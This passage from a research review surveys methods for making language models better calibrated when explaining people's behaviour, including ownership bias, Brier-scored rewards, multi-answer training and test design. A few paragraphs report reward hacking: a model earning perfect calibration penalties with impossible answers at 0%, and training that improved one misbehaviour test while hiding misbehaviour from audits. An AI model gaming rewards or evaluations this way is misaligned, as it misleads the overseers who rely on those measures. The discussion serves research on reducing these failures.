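Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested the effect of ownership more directly. They gave models a question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the model's own part of the conversation or in the user's message. The table shows how many points more confident the models were when the answer appeared as their own:

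| How the model expressed confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of replying that the answer is true | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| A percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

In this test, the researchers put each of the four options into the model's part of the conversation in turn, so three of the four answers presented as its own were wrong. The extra confidence therefore came from the answer's place in the conversation, not from how the model had reached it. The six open models showed the same bias on mathematics problems and on general knowledge questions without listed options.

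The proposed remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. For the friend's reply, this could mean starting a new conversation, pasting in the facts and the explanation that she was hurt, and asking how likely that explanation is. In the main test, ECE was 0.10 to 0.26 lower on average for the open models, depending on how they expressed their confidence.

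This remedy could backfire if a model tends to agree with its user. That tendency didn't dominate in these tests, where models were less confident in the user's answers than in their own, but the questions had objective answers and no user was upset. Anthropic's graders found excessive agreement much more often in conversations about relationships than overall, so it may be safer to attribute the explanation to someone other than the user. Kumaran and colleagues' result suggests that this also removes the model's attachment to the explanation, though they measured changes of answer on factual questions.

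Presenting the answer as the user's reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. When the models judged the four options separately, their confidence totaled 198% to 315%, depending on the method, for answers presented as their own, and 135% to 243% for answers presented as the user's. As with the analysts' probabilities, a program could correct these totals afterwards.

The remedy may also do little to improve discrimination, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't measure. The models' confidence was only weakly related to whether an answer was right, so part of the improvement may just be a general drop in confidence, like the step from model A to model B in the earlier example. Ordinary training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant had also raised ECE by 0.13 on average, and changing where an answer appears doesn't undo it.

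### Longer reasoning and hedging words

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much effort the models put into it. More effort doesn't reliably make the models better calibrated. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models 400 questions about populations, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The models gave an estimate and a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the level of effort.

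With more effort, the models gave wider ranges relative to their estimates, but the ranges didn't reliably contain the true figure more often. Accuracy didn't improve consistently either. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% of the true figure at low effort to 39% at medium effort and 37% at high effort, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23% throughout.

To judge people, a model needs base rates, such as the share of friends who are hurt when somebody cancels. If it has to supply that figure itself, it will probably be too sure of it as well. Hobor and colleagues corrected the ranges by widening them according to the errors on questions with known answers, but nobody has such answers for one person's friends.

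They also describe a study by Lacombe and colleagues in which longer reasoning made calibration worse, because accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high. So the evidence on calibration ranges from no consistent effect to harm, but neither study required the models to consider rival explanations while they reasoned. A model can write a thousand words elaborating its first idea, much as people who explained one outcome came to find it more likely.

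Hedging words in a model's reasoning are a poor guide to its confidence. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) had nine models reason about 21,500 multiple-choice questions and looked for phrases associated with a high probability for the chosen option. In a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on a Qwen model, "maybe", "perhaps" and "option" were associated with higher confidence, while "double check" and "make sure" were associated with lower confidence. In another version, based on Llama, a phrase containing "double check" was associated with higher confidence.

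The researchers then told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. They conclude that this improves calibration without reducing accuracy, but their results don't support that for every model. The Llama version's expected calibration error fell from 0.245 to 0.079, but its accuracy also fell from 62% to 25%, which would leave a user worse off.

When told to avoid these phrases, Qwen3 did improve. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 83% and its ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.166. But it improved almost as much when the researchers told it to use the phrases (82% and 0.167), so avoiding them can't explain both results. Perhaps the extra instruction changed how Qwen3 reasoned in some other way. Banning "maybe" from a model's reasoning about the friend is unlikely to help reliably.

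### ACH and other routines as prompts

Models can also follow the written procedures that intelligence analysts use. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 988 cases from research papers, company filings, accident investigations and reports of computer failures. They removed the conclusions and asked 15 models for hypotheses worth investigating.

Each model did this in two ways. In one, it answered in a single pass. In the other, it could choose several routines from a library of 12 and apply them in sequence. The library included ACH, arguing against the leading hypothesis, and reconstructing how the situation looked to the people involved. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned its verdicts into ratings, rather like chess ratings. These are five of the 15 models:

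| Model | Single pass | With routines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1307.9 | 1396.1 | +88.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1578.4 | 1597.5 | +19.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1645.1 | 1652.4 | +7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1536.7 | 1492.9 | −43.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1643.4 | 1585.7 | −57.7 |

Ratings rose for nine models and fell for six, and the average change was almost exactly zero, but the effect differed by field. In the three scientific fields, where each model submitted one hypothesis, the routines lowered the ratings of 12 models, and the average change was −25 points. In finance, computer failures and accidents, where a model could submit several hypotheses, they raised the ratings of 11 models, and the average change was +25 points.

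Routines that generate rival explanations may be more useful when the answer can include several of them. The subject matter also differs, so the number of hypotheses may not be the cause. Explaining a friend's reply is more like explaining an accident than proposing a scientific theory, because the event has already happened and could have had several causes.

Zhong and colleagues noticed that the routines did harm when they led some models to find several good explanations but leave most of them out of the final answer. A prompt should therefore ask for the rival explanations and their probabilities in the final answer, where the user can see them.

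The experiment can't show whether ACH helps, because the models chose their own routines and the ratings cover whole sequences. The ACH routine in the library also ranks hypotheses by counting inconsistent evidence, the rule that produced a four-way tie over the detainee's tribe. The judging model had instructions to prefer a few well-grounded hypotheses to many loosely grounded ones, which may have counted against routines that produce long lists. The ratings also measure how good the hypotheses look, not how often they were true or how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

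### Working out what people are trying to do

The experiments on self-critique, visible answers and reasoning effort didn't require models to explain why a particular person did something. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* comes closer. It tested how well Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma understood messages that people posted on Twitter during disasters. In one task, the models decided whether the writer was seeking or offering help. In another, they identified the topic, such as donations or damaged infrastructure.

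One message mentioned people whose horses needed shelter from a wildfire and gave a link. When told to think step by step, Llama 3 classified the message as a request for help. When the researchers' prompt made it first write down the writer's goal, it wrote that the goal was to connect horse owners with shelter, and then correctly classified the message as an offer of help. For the topic task, the model first summarized the message to bring out its context.

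The researchers also tried a review prompt. After the model had answered, they told it to remove bias from its answer and answer again. The table shows scores for the task about seeking or offering help. The score, called macro-F1, penalises both missed and wrongly assigned messages, and gives each category equal weight:

| Fire and model | Step by step | Answer, then "remove bias" | Writer's goal first |
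|---|---|---|---|
| Lilac fire, Llama 3 | 80.8 | 79.6 | 88.7 |
| Lilac fire, Mistral | 77.6 | 74.0 | 81.8 |
| Thomas fire, Llama 3 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| Thomas fire, Mistral | 79.4 | 79.2 | 87.4 |

Writing down the goal first raised scores by 3.7 to 8.0 points in all four cases, while the review didn't help in any. This resembles Lord and colleagues' finding that telling people to be fair did less to reduce bias than having them consider the opposite. On the topic task in English, writing the summary first raised scores by 1.2 to 5.3 points. In other languages the results were less consistent, and the review prompt sometimes did better.

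The models needed no extra facts about the writer, because they worked out the goal from the message. Goals and summaries written by another model worked about as well in most cases. But the models were prompted for a single goal, not for rival ones. If Llama 3 had misread the goal, the prompt would probably have made the wrong answer more likely. The researchers infer the drop in bias from the rise in accuracy, and they didn't measure confidence. The results are therefore direct evidence that a prompt can help models understand what people are doing, but only indirect evidence about listing rival explanations.

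### Before or after the first answer

The order of the steps may explain part of this difference. If a model names rival explanations before it answers, it has no earlier answer to stick to. When asked to criticise an answer it has already given, it may defend that answer or give too much weight to the objection. The disaster experiment can't isolate the effect of order, because "remove bias" and "think about the user's goal" differ in content as well as in timing.

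Asking a model for rival explanations early helps less if the user's question already assumes an answer. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, found that models' accuracy changed when a question's wording presupposed a claim. For example, "Why is she annoyed with me?" presupposes that a friend is annoyed. The user could leave that open by asking "What could explain this reply?"

A direct test would give a model invented episodes with known explanations and randomly assign each to one of three procedures:

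| Procedure | Before the final judgement | First answer visible at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals first | The model lists rival explanations | There is none |
| Criticism, answer visible | The model answers, then lists rivals | Yes |
| Criticism, answer hidden | The model answers, then lists rivals | No |

Each procedure would end with the same question, which would ask for a probability for every explanation. Comparing the two criticism procedures would show how much keeping the first answer visible affects those probabilities. Comparing "rivals first" with "criticism, answer hidden" would show whether a model writes worse rivals after it has answered, for example by choosing ones that are easy to dismiss.

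A model might also favour an explanation before it writes anything. With an open model, an experimenter can check by reading the probabilities the model gives to the explanations before it starts the list, then running the procedure in a fresh conversation.

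## Training a model to hold several hypotheses

A user who is sure a friend was hurt probably won't ask a model for other explanations. Training could make the model consider them anyway, but the usual training for reasoning pushes models towards a single answer.

### Why one right answer drives out the others

In that training, a model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and earns one point if the answer is right and none if it is wrong. Suppose the model has to explain many cases of three missed calls. The true reason is lost interest in 50% of them, a sick relative in 25%, a wrong calendar in 20% and something else in 5%. A model that named each reason as often as it was true would be right in about 36% of cases (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.2² + 0.05²), while one that always named lost interest would be right in 50%. Training strengthens the answers that score higher, so the model gradually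 stops giving the other explanations.

The reward also doesn't depend on confidence. "Lost interest, 95% sure" gets the same reward as "lost interest, 50% sure", and admitting ignorance gets no more than a wrong answer. In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, researcher Mehul Damani explains that a model trained this way "naturally learns to guess when it is unsure".

### Scoring the confidence too

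Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that confidence counts. Their model gives an answer and a confidence $q$. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

The subtracted part is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

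The model gets the highest average reward, $p^2$, when it chooses the most likely answer and states its true chance $p$ of being right. Answering "lost interest" with 50% confidence gives an average reward of 0.25. The same answer with 90% confidence gives 0.09, and answering "sick relative" with 25% confidence gives 0.06.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by offering an impossible explanation and giving it 0%. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models might learn this trick when trained with earlier methods that rewarded only calibration. The type of penalty matters as well. If the logarithmic score, another common measure, replaced the Brier score, the impossible explanation would earn more (0) than "lost interest" at 50% (−0.19).

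The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotPotQA questions that require information from two paragraphs. The model got eight paragraphs with each question, but one or both of the necessary ones were often missing. Some models were also told to analyse their doubts before stating how confident they were, by pointing out where their reasoning might be wrong and mentioning other approaches that could lead to different answers.

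| Reward in training | Analysed its doubts in the test | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong only | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| With Brier penalty | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| With Brier penalty | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The instruction to look for doubts and alternatives barely improved calibration by itself. The penalty improved it a great deal, even when the model skipped the analysis during the test. (That model had practised the analysis throughout its training, so we can't tell how well it would have done without ever learning it.)

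The penalty also improved discrimination. AUROC rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.69 on HotPotQA and 0.68 on the other tests, so the model didn't just become less confident about everything. Among the four invented models from the beginning, it moved from A towards C while giving only one answer.

### Rewarding a set of answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give several answers in one reply. The prompt required a fixed number of different answers and told the model to consider separately why each could be right or wrong. The model earned a point for every right answer, and nothing at all if it repeated one. In another version it also gave each answer a confidence and lost the average Brier score. For $K$ answers, the reward in that version is

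$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-y_i)^2$$

One of their tests, DDXPlus, consists of patients' symptoms and medical histories. For each patient there is a list of plausible diseases, and a diagnosis counts as right if it is on that list. One patient was a 61-year-old man who was coughing up blood and had chest pain, fever and a rash. His list had nine diseases. The model trained with the penalty gave these three answers:

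| Diagnosis | Confidence | On the patient's list | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) | 0.45 | No | 0.45² = 0.20 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | Yes | 0.65² = 0.42 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.20 | Yes | 0.80² = 0.64 |

Two right answers earn 2 points and the average squared error is 0.42, so the reward is 1.58. Pneumonia and tuberculosis are both on the list, so the model would have earned the full 2 points by giving them 100% each and the embolism 0%. Instead, its confidences add up to 100%, as if only one disease could be right.

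In this test, a confidence is the probability that a disease is plausible enough to be on the list, not that it made the patient ill. A manager needs the probability that an explanation is true. HotPotQA is closer to her problem because each question has one right answer and some of the evidence is missing. The researchers also used MBPP, a set of short programming tasks that can have several correct solutions.

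The table compares four ways of training the model. ECE is for the model's top answer.

| Trained to give | Right diagnoses in three answers | Top diagnosis right | ECE, DDXPlus | ECE, HotPotQA | ECE, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.62 | 50% | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| One answer, with penalty | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Three answers | 0.79 | 42% | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Three answers, with penalty | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

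The one-answer models produced their three diagnoses in three separate replies. (Puri and colleagues' formula defines coverage as a share of the three answers, but their table labels it as a number of right answers, and only that reading fits the models' accuracy and confidence.)

Training the model to give three answers made it find more of the plausible diseases. Across 30 diagnoses per patient, the model trained to give one answer produced about four different diagnoses, while the model trained to give three produced about eight. The three-answer model also found more correct diagnoses.

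But the top diagnosis was right less often. Most of this loss seems to come from having to write a list, not from the new training. When the researchers prompted the one-answer model for three diagnoses, its top diagnosis was right 42% of the time, and its lists included an average of 0.67 correct diagnoses. The new training raised that average to 0.79 without affecting the top diagnosis. A user who wants only the best guess would do better with the model trained for one answer.

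### What the list does and what the scoring does

The list alone cut ECE on DDXPlus from 0.34 to 0.16, and the penalty alone cut it to 0.02. So a model can become well calibrated on this test without listing any rivals. But the list also provides the names of the other diseases, which a doctor can use to decide what to test for.

On HotPotQA, adding the list to the penalty made calibration worse, raising ECE from 0.13 to 0.31. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, even though training allowed lower totals and withheld the reward only when the total went above 100%. Because the questions were so hard, the right answer was among the three only 27% of the time, and the total should usually have been far lower.

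The same habit may explain why the list was so well calibrated on DDXPlus. If three confidences total about 100%, the top one will often be near 45%. On DDXPlus the top diagnosis was right 43% of the time, and an ECE of 0.01 means that average confidence was within about a point of that. On HotPotQA the top answer was right only 19% of the time. If the model was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.31 implies an average confidence of around 50%, close to the average on DDXPlus.

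The penalty did not correct this, although in principle it should have. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and Puri and colleagues think this model too rarely produced a lower total.

The excellent ECE on DDXPlus also hides weak discrimination, so a developer who looked only at ECE would think the problem solved. The model trained for three answers with the penalty had a Brier score of 0.24. Giving every top diagnosis a confidence of 43%, without looking at the patient, would have scored 0.25 (0.43 × 0.57). The model trained for one answer with the penalty also scored 0.24, compared with 0.25 for a constant 55%. Both models are close to model B, which is calibrated but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

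### Room for an answer that isn't on the list

Puri and colleagues' prompt had no catch-all, so the model had nowhere to put the probability that all three answers were wrong. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, included one. Their prompt tells a model to propose several answers, always add "None of the above", and give each a probability so that the total is 100%. They compared this with two simpler prompts. Here are GPT-4.1's averages on HotPotQA and a set of medical cases, neither of which came with answer options:

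| The model had to state | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its confidence in one answer | 67.2% | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| Two guesses, with a confidence for each | 64.8% | 0.186 | 0.705 |
| Several answers and "None of the above", totalling 100% | 66.9% | 0.100 | 0.718 |

The prompt improved calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy, which is some of the best evidence that considering rival explanations helps a model. It helped less with GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers. Across all five main tests, GPT-5-mini's ECE fell from 0.154 to 0.104.

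The "None of the above" option accounts for much of the benefit, at least in small models. When Wang and colleagues removed it from the prompt, the expected calibration error of Qwen3-4B on HotPotQA rose from 0.32 to 0.59. For GPT-4.1 it rose only from 0.17 to 0.21, perhaps because that model's list included the right answer more often.

They then trained Qwen3-4B with Damani and colleagues' reward, and gave it −1 whenever its probabilities didn't total 100%. On HotPotQA, its ECE was 0.029, compared with 0.054 for the same model trained to state one confidence. Adding the list was slightly better than using the penalty alone, whereas it did harm in Puri and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models and questions, so the catch-all may not be the only reason their results differed.

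Having a program divide each probability by the total, the correction described earlier, can work less well than requiring the model to make its probabilities add up to 100%. When Wang and colleagues compared the two for GPT-4.1 on HotPotQA, calibration was about equally good, but AUROC was 0.70 with division and 0.77 when the model did this itself. One likely reason is that dividing can erase real doubt. A model that gives one explanation 30% and another 10% is unsure of both, but dividing turns the 30% into 75%. Division did no such harm on some multiple-choice questions, so it is safest when the options are complete.

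A model can also reach a total of 100% by adjusting the figures arbitrarily. Wang and colleagues give an example of a model's reasoning about a question with nine options. The model first gave five poor options 0%, then raised them to 5% each so that every option had a share. This brought the total to 115%, so it cut them to 2% each. Nothing it had learned about those options justified the changes. The leading option ended up with 60%, although it had received 98% when the model was prompted for a single confidence.

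Mathematics was an exception. On olympiad problems, prompting Qwen3-4B for several answers lowered its accuracy from 73% to 67% and worsened its calibration, although training recovered the loss. Wang and colleagues point out that each step of a mathematical argument is either right or wrong, which leaves few plausible alternatives. Explaining a colleague's absence is much more like the questions where asking for several answers helped.

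### Training a model to look for contrary evidence

A model that lists three explanations may still look only for evidence that supports its favourite. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues studied this in *Failing to Falsify* (2026), using a game that the psychologist Peter Wason invented in 1960. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule. It then alternates between guessing the rule and proposing three new numbers, and learns each time whether the new numbers fit.

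Suppose the numbers are 12, −36 and −36, and the hidden rule is that all three are even. A model might guess that the last two numbers must be equal and try 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6. Both fit the hidden rule, so its wrong guess looks better each time. If it tried 2, 4, 6, it would learn that the guess was wrong, because those numbers fit the hidden rule even though the last two differ.

Jhaveri and colleagues call a test incompatible if it doesn't fit the model's current guess, and they measured each model's ratio of incompatible to compatible tests. A low ratio is an imperfect sign of confirmation bias, because a compatible test can also disprove the guess if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess.

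The researchers tried two prompts that had helped people. With the first, the model had to pick a feature of the example, imagine three numbers with the opposite feature, and test whether they still fit the rule. With the second, it had to find two rules, one for "DAX" triples and one for "MED" triples. DAX was the hidden rule and MED covered everything else, so a triple that didn't fit the hidden rule counted as an example of MED instead of a failure.

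The published summary says that such prompts raised success from 42% to 56%. Those are the averages for the six models that reasoned before answering. The other five gained little or got worse:

| | Ordinary prompt | Opposites prompt | Two-rule prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models that reason first | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models that answer directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Across all eleven models, the success rate rose from about 32% to 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of them, improved only from 73% to 78%, so today's much stronger models may have less to gain.

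A game counted as a success if any of the model's guesses was right, even if the model later dropped it. With 45 rounds, a prompt that made a model guess more varied rules would raise its score even if the model couldn't tell which guess was best. The researchers also didn't ask models how confident they were. Their results show that looking for contrary evidence can help a model think of the right hypothesis, but not that the model will be appropriately confident in it.

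### From a prompt to a habit

Next, Jhaveri and colleagues tried to make the habit permanent. They had Qwen3 models play 1,600 games with the opposites prompt and recorded every test the models proposed, 72,000 in all. Then they fine-tuned models to produce the same reasoning and tests from the ordinary prompt. The training data included games the models had lost, because the aim was to teach models how to test a guess.

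They tried the fine-tuned models on new number rules and on two quite different tasks. In one, a causal game, the model had to work out which objects turn on a machine and how they combine. In the other, it solved competition mathematics problems and got up to five more attempts after hearing that its answer was wrong. These are the results for models that learned from their own prompted behaviour:

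| Task | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-32B before | Qwen3-32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New number rules | 21% | 35% | 41% | 64% |
| Causal game | 32% | 34% | 57% | 77% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 33% | 60% | 73% | 80% |
| Beyond AIME (mathematics) | 30% | 40% | 52% | 54% |

On new number rules, fine-tuning worked about as well as the prompt, which had given 36% and 61%. The habit clearly carried over to the causal game only in the larger model, and to mathematics only in the smaller one. The larger model may have had less room to improve at mathematics, but that doesn't explain why the smaller one gained almost nothing in the causal game. Even for the larger model, the opposites prompt worked better in the causal game (86%) than fine-tuning did (77%).

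In the mathematics test, the researchers told the models when they were wrong, so the models only had to look for another approach. But a user seldom tells a model that its theory about a colleague is mistaken.

In a conversation about the missed calls, the model could run the equivalent of an incompatible test by asking a question whose answer might count against the explanation that the colleague has lost interest, such as whether the colleague also missed the calls arranged by the local office. The women in Snyder and Swann's interviews tended not to ask such questions. A manager won't answer 45 of them, so the model would also have to learn which one is worth asking.

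### Written principles

Developers also train models on written descriptions of good behaviour. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, in training. Claude usually can't check who is writing to it, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message, then choose the response that would be best for the whole group. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming bad intent on thin evidence.

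Claude can hold several hypotheses and consider base rates by imagining everyone who might send a message. It doesn't have to decide which sender it has. It should refuse if even a very small share of senders could do great harm with the answer, and it can help if the possible harm is slight, even when many senders have poor motives. This makes sense for choosing a response, but the manager wants to know why one colleague missed the calls, and the colleague isn't the person writing. For her question, Claude could instead imagine everyone who misses three calls in a fortnight and ask what their reasons were.

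The warning about bad intent is meant to stop a model from concluding too much, but a model might learn from it never to consider unkind explanations. Gemma already behaves somewhat like this with whistleblowers, rarely mentioning that they might be acting out of spite. A better principle for judging people would be to consider unkind explanations but give them no more probability than the evidence supports.

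Whether a principle affects behaviour in new situations depends on how developers teach it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave well in ethical dilemmas that resembled one of the company's tests for misbehaviour. This improved the models' results on that test but not on separate automated audits. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The benefits were broader when models trained on documents about Claude's constitution, fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, and conversations in which Claude advises a user on a hard ethical problem, even though these materials did not resemble the tests.

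By analogy, a model trained on a thousand stories about missed calls may learn to list explanations for missed calls but still treat it as certain that a cancelled dinner hurt a friend. Adding texts that explain why people misjudge each other might help the model consider several explanations in other situations too. The analogy to Anthropic's work is loose, because Anthropic measured misbehaviour, not calibration.

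Training on confidence carries over to new subjects to some extent. Damani and colleagues' model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on the kind of question it had trained on and 0.21 on other tests, where a model trained only on whether its answers were right did much worse, at 0.46. Wang and colleagues found that the improvement was larger in one direction than the other. Training on HotPotQA cut ECE on medical cases from 0.34 to 0.16, while training on medical cases cut ECE on HotPotQA only from 0.32 to 0.24. Neither study tested whether this training carries over to judgements about people.

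### A training set for judgements about people

Nobody has trained a model in this way on people's motives, but the experiments suggest that every training case would need a known reason for the person's behavior. Such cases are hard to find. With enough of them, a developer could remove evidence from some, as Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs from HotPotQA. One version of a case would include the calendar entry that shows the calls at three in the morning, and another would leave it out. The model should be nearly certain with the entry and undecided without it, so the pair would teach it when to be confident, not just to be less confident.

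The incomplete cases must also have different true reasons. If a writer invents 100 stories of missed calls and makes lost interest the answer to all of them, a model that always gives lost interest a probability of 100% will be perfectly calibrated in training but badly overconfident afterwards. Each reason should be about as common in the cases as it is in real life. In some cases the true reason should be one the model is unlikely to propose, so it learns to leave some probability for the catch-all.

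The cases also need to break the patterns that models already follow. Some should include a person who reports a colleague out of spite, and others a person who keeps quiet to protect somebody. Each case could also appear with the genders swapped and the true reason unchanged, since Sharma and colleagues found that models' verdicts often depend on gender.

A few hundred written examples could teach the model the format before reinforcement learning begins, but they can also make it less accurate. Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned one version of their mathematics model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty. It became the best calibrated of their models, but its accuracy on other subjects was 44%, compared with 51% for the version without this step. Putting the format in the prompt during training may be safer.

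### Rewarding balance instead of accuracy

It would be a mistake to score such a model by having another model grade how balanced its replies sound. This would be the easiest method, but a reply can sound balanced whatever the evidence is. *UCPO* (2026) describes a related problem, in which models trained with rewards for expressing uncertainty exploit those rewards or become overconfident.

A Brier score for the whole list avoids this. For every explanation, including the catch-all, it squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for the true reason, 0 for the others), then adds up the squares. The table shows the average penalty for three kinds of reply about the missed calls. For replies given before anyone looks at the calendar, the averages assume the shares given at the start of this section. After someone looks, the assumed probabilities are 95% for the wrong calendar,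 2% each for lost interest and a sick relative, and 1% for anything else.

| Reply | Before seeing the calendar | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for the most likely explanation | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 25% for each of the four | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The probabilities that the evidence supports | 0.65 | 0.10 |

A grader looking for balance might give full marks to a reply that assigns equal probability to all four explanations, whether or not anyone has seen the calendar. The Brier score penalises that reply slightly before the calendar is seen and heavily afterwards, when the model is ignoring good evidence. It also penalises a reply that is certain too early.

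Even this score can reward vague explanations. A person or program has to decide whether the model's explanation matches the true reason, and a vague explanation matches almost anything. "Personal reasons" covers a sick relative, boredom and a secret job search, so a model could earn a high score by giving it a probability of 90%, which would tell the manager almost nothing. The developer could prevent this by fixing the list of explanations for each case in advance, at a similar level of detail. But then the model wouldn't practice thinking of explanations itself, so some of the training would have to use open questions and a strict grader that rejects vague answers.

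## How to measure whether the method works

Researchers can score a model's probabilities, in training or in a test, only if they know why the person really acted. They can use real cases that were later resolved, or construct cases whose probabilities follow from stated numbers. They can also leave a case undecidable on purpose, or write two versions that differ by one decisive fact. A good test needs several kinds of case, because a model can do well on any one kind for the wrong reason.

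### Real cases

Research on lie detection shows that reliable answers about real people are scarce. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on programs that judge from a text whether its writer is lying. Only 36 reports used statements whose truth the researchers could check, such as descriptions of an object or a staged crime. In another 75, the researchers inferred the truth from sources such as court decisions or readers' impressions. A program that scores well against these inferred answers may only have learned to agree with the people who supplied them.

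The programs were right about 74% of the time on average, and their accuracy depended more on the quality of the data than on how advanced the program was. Loconte and colleagues also say that lies people tell for their own reasons are more realistic than lies told in a laboratory, but harder to verify.

Only real cases can show whether a model is well calibrated in ordinary life, but the cases that get resolved aren't typical. A colleague with a sick relative will probably say so eventually, while one who has lost interest may never admit it. A collection of resolved cases could therefore contain too many innocent explanations.

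A model may also have read about a published case in training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which tested whether models can tell human writing from AI writing, avoided this problem by using unpublished chat messages that students had written for the study.

### Cases with calculable probabilities

The detainee from Zuma was a constructed case, in which the published percentages determined the right answer. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, generate such cases automatically. Their program invents classes of protein with made-up names and random properties, so a model can't know them from training. It then works out how probable each class is after every experiment. One measure of a model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

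$$D = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the correct probability of explanation $i$ and $q_i$ is the model's. In the earlier calculation about the missed calls, the correct probabilities were about 50%, 25%, 20% and 6%. A model that assigns 85% to lost interest and 5% to each of the other three explanations has a divergence of 0.59, while one that assigns 25% to each of the four has a divergence of 0.29. The measure especially penalizes a model that rules out an explanation too early, because $D$ grows without limit as $q_i$ approaches zero. It also gives a score for a single case, whereas measuring calibration on real cases takes many.

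Filbry and colleagues found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first, but that modern reasoning models could compute the probabilities exactly. A perfect score on such a test is therefore only weak evidence that a model can answer the manager's question well, because there nobody supplies the explanations or their base rates. But if a model passes this test and fails on real cases, its arithmetic is probably not the problem.

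With constructed cases, evaluators can also change only the base rate. If they change the firm's records so that the odds of lost interest double before the manager looks at the missed calls, the odds afterwards should double too. Laubrock ran this check on judgments about who wrote a text. Models trained only to predict text adjusted their odds too little, and most of the assistants built from them adjusted too much.

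### Undecidable cases and decisive facts

*BBQ* (2021) is a set of 58,492 questions about social stereotypes. Each template has a short context that leaves out information needed to answer the question, and an addition that supplies it. The missed-calls cases proposed for training follow the same design, with versions that include the calendar entry and versions that omit it.

On the short version, a good judge spreads its probability over several explanations. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models recognise questions they can't answer, accepts a reply to an ambiguous question if it acknowledges the ambiguity, even if it then answers each reading. This rule is reasonable for wording, but it doesn't check how much probability each explanation gets. Undecidable cases can reveal premature certainty, but without known base rates they can't show whether lost interest should get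 50% or 25%.

A model can also pass every undecidable case by never reaching a conclusion. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) found that prompts against bias helped somewhat on BBQ when the context was ambiguous, but the models then often answered "Unknown" when the context settled the question. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) likewise found that such prompts sharply lowered accuracy on questions the context settled. Both papers tested warnings against prejudice, not requests for rival explanations, but such requests could easily have the same effect.

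A test needs pairs of examples in which one added fact should make the model confident. The edit can be very small. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) pairs "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" with versions that begin "I'm worried" and "I'm sorry to share that".

The danger is that a model learns a shortcut, for instance that any mention of a calendar means the colleague is innocent. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, avoid this in questions about whether to use a tool by writing them in groups of four. A humidifier and a dehumidifier each appear once with a very dry room and once with a dangerously wet one, so neither the tool nor the room gives away the answer. The same design works for the missed calls:

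| | Missed only calls arranged from abroad | Missed only calls arranged locally |
|---|---|---|
| **Calendar shows calls from abroad at the wrong time** | Wrong calendar | Another reason |
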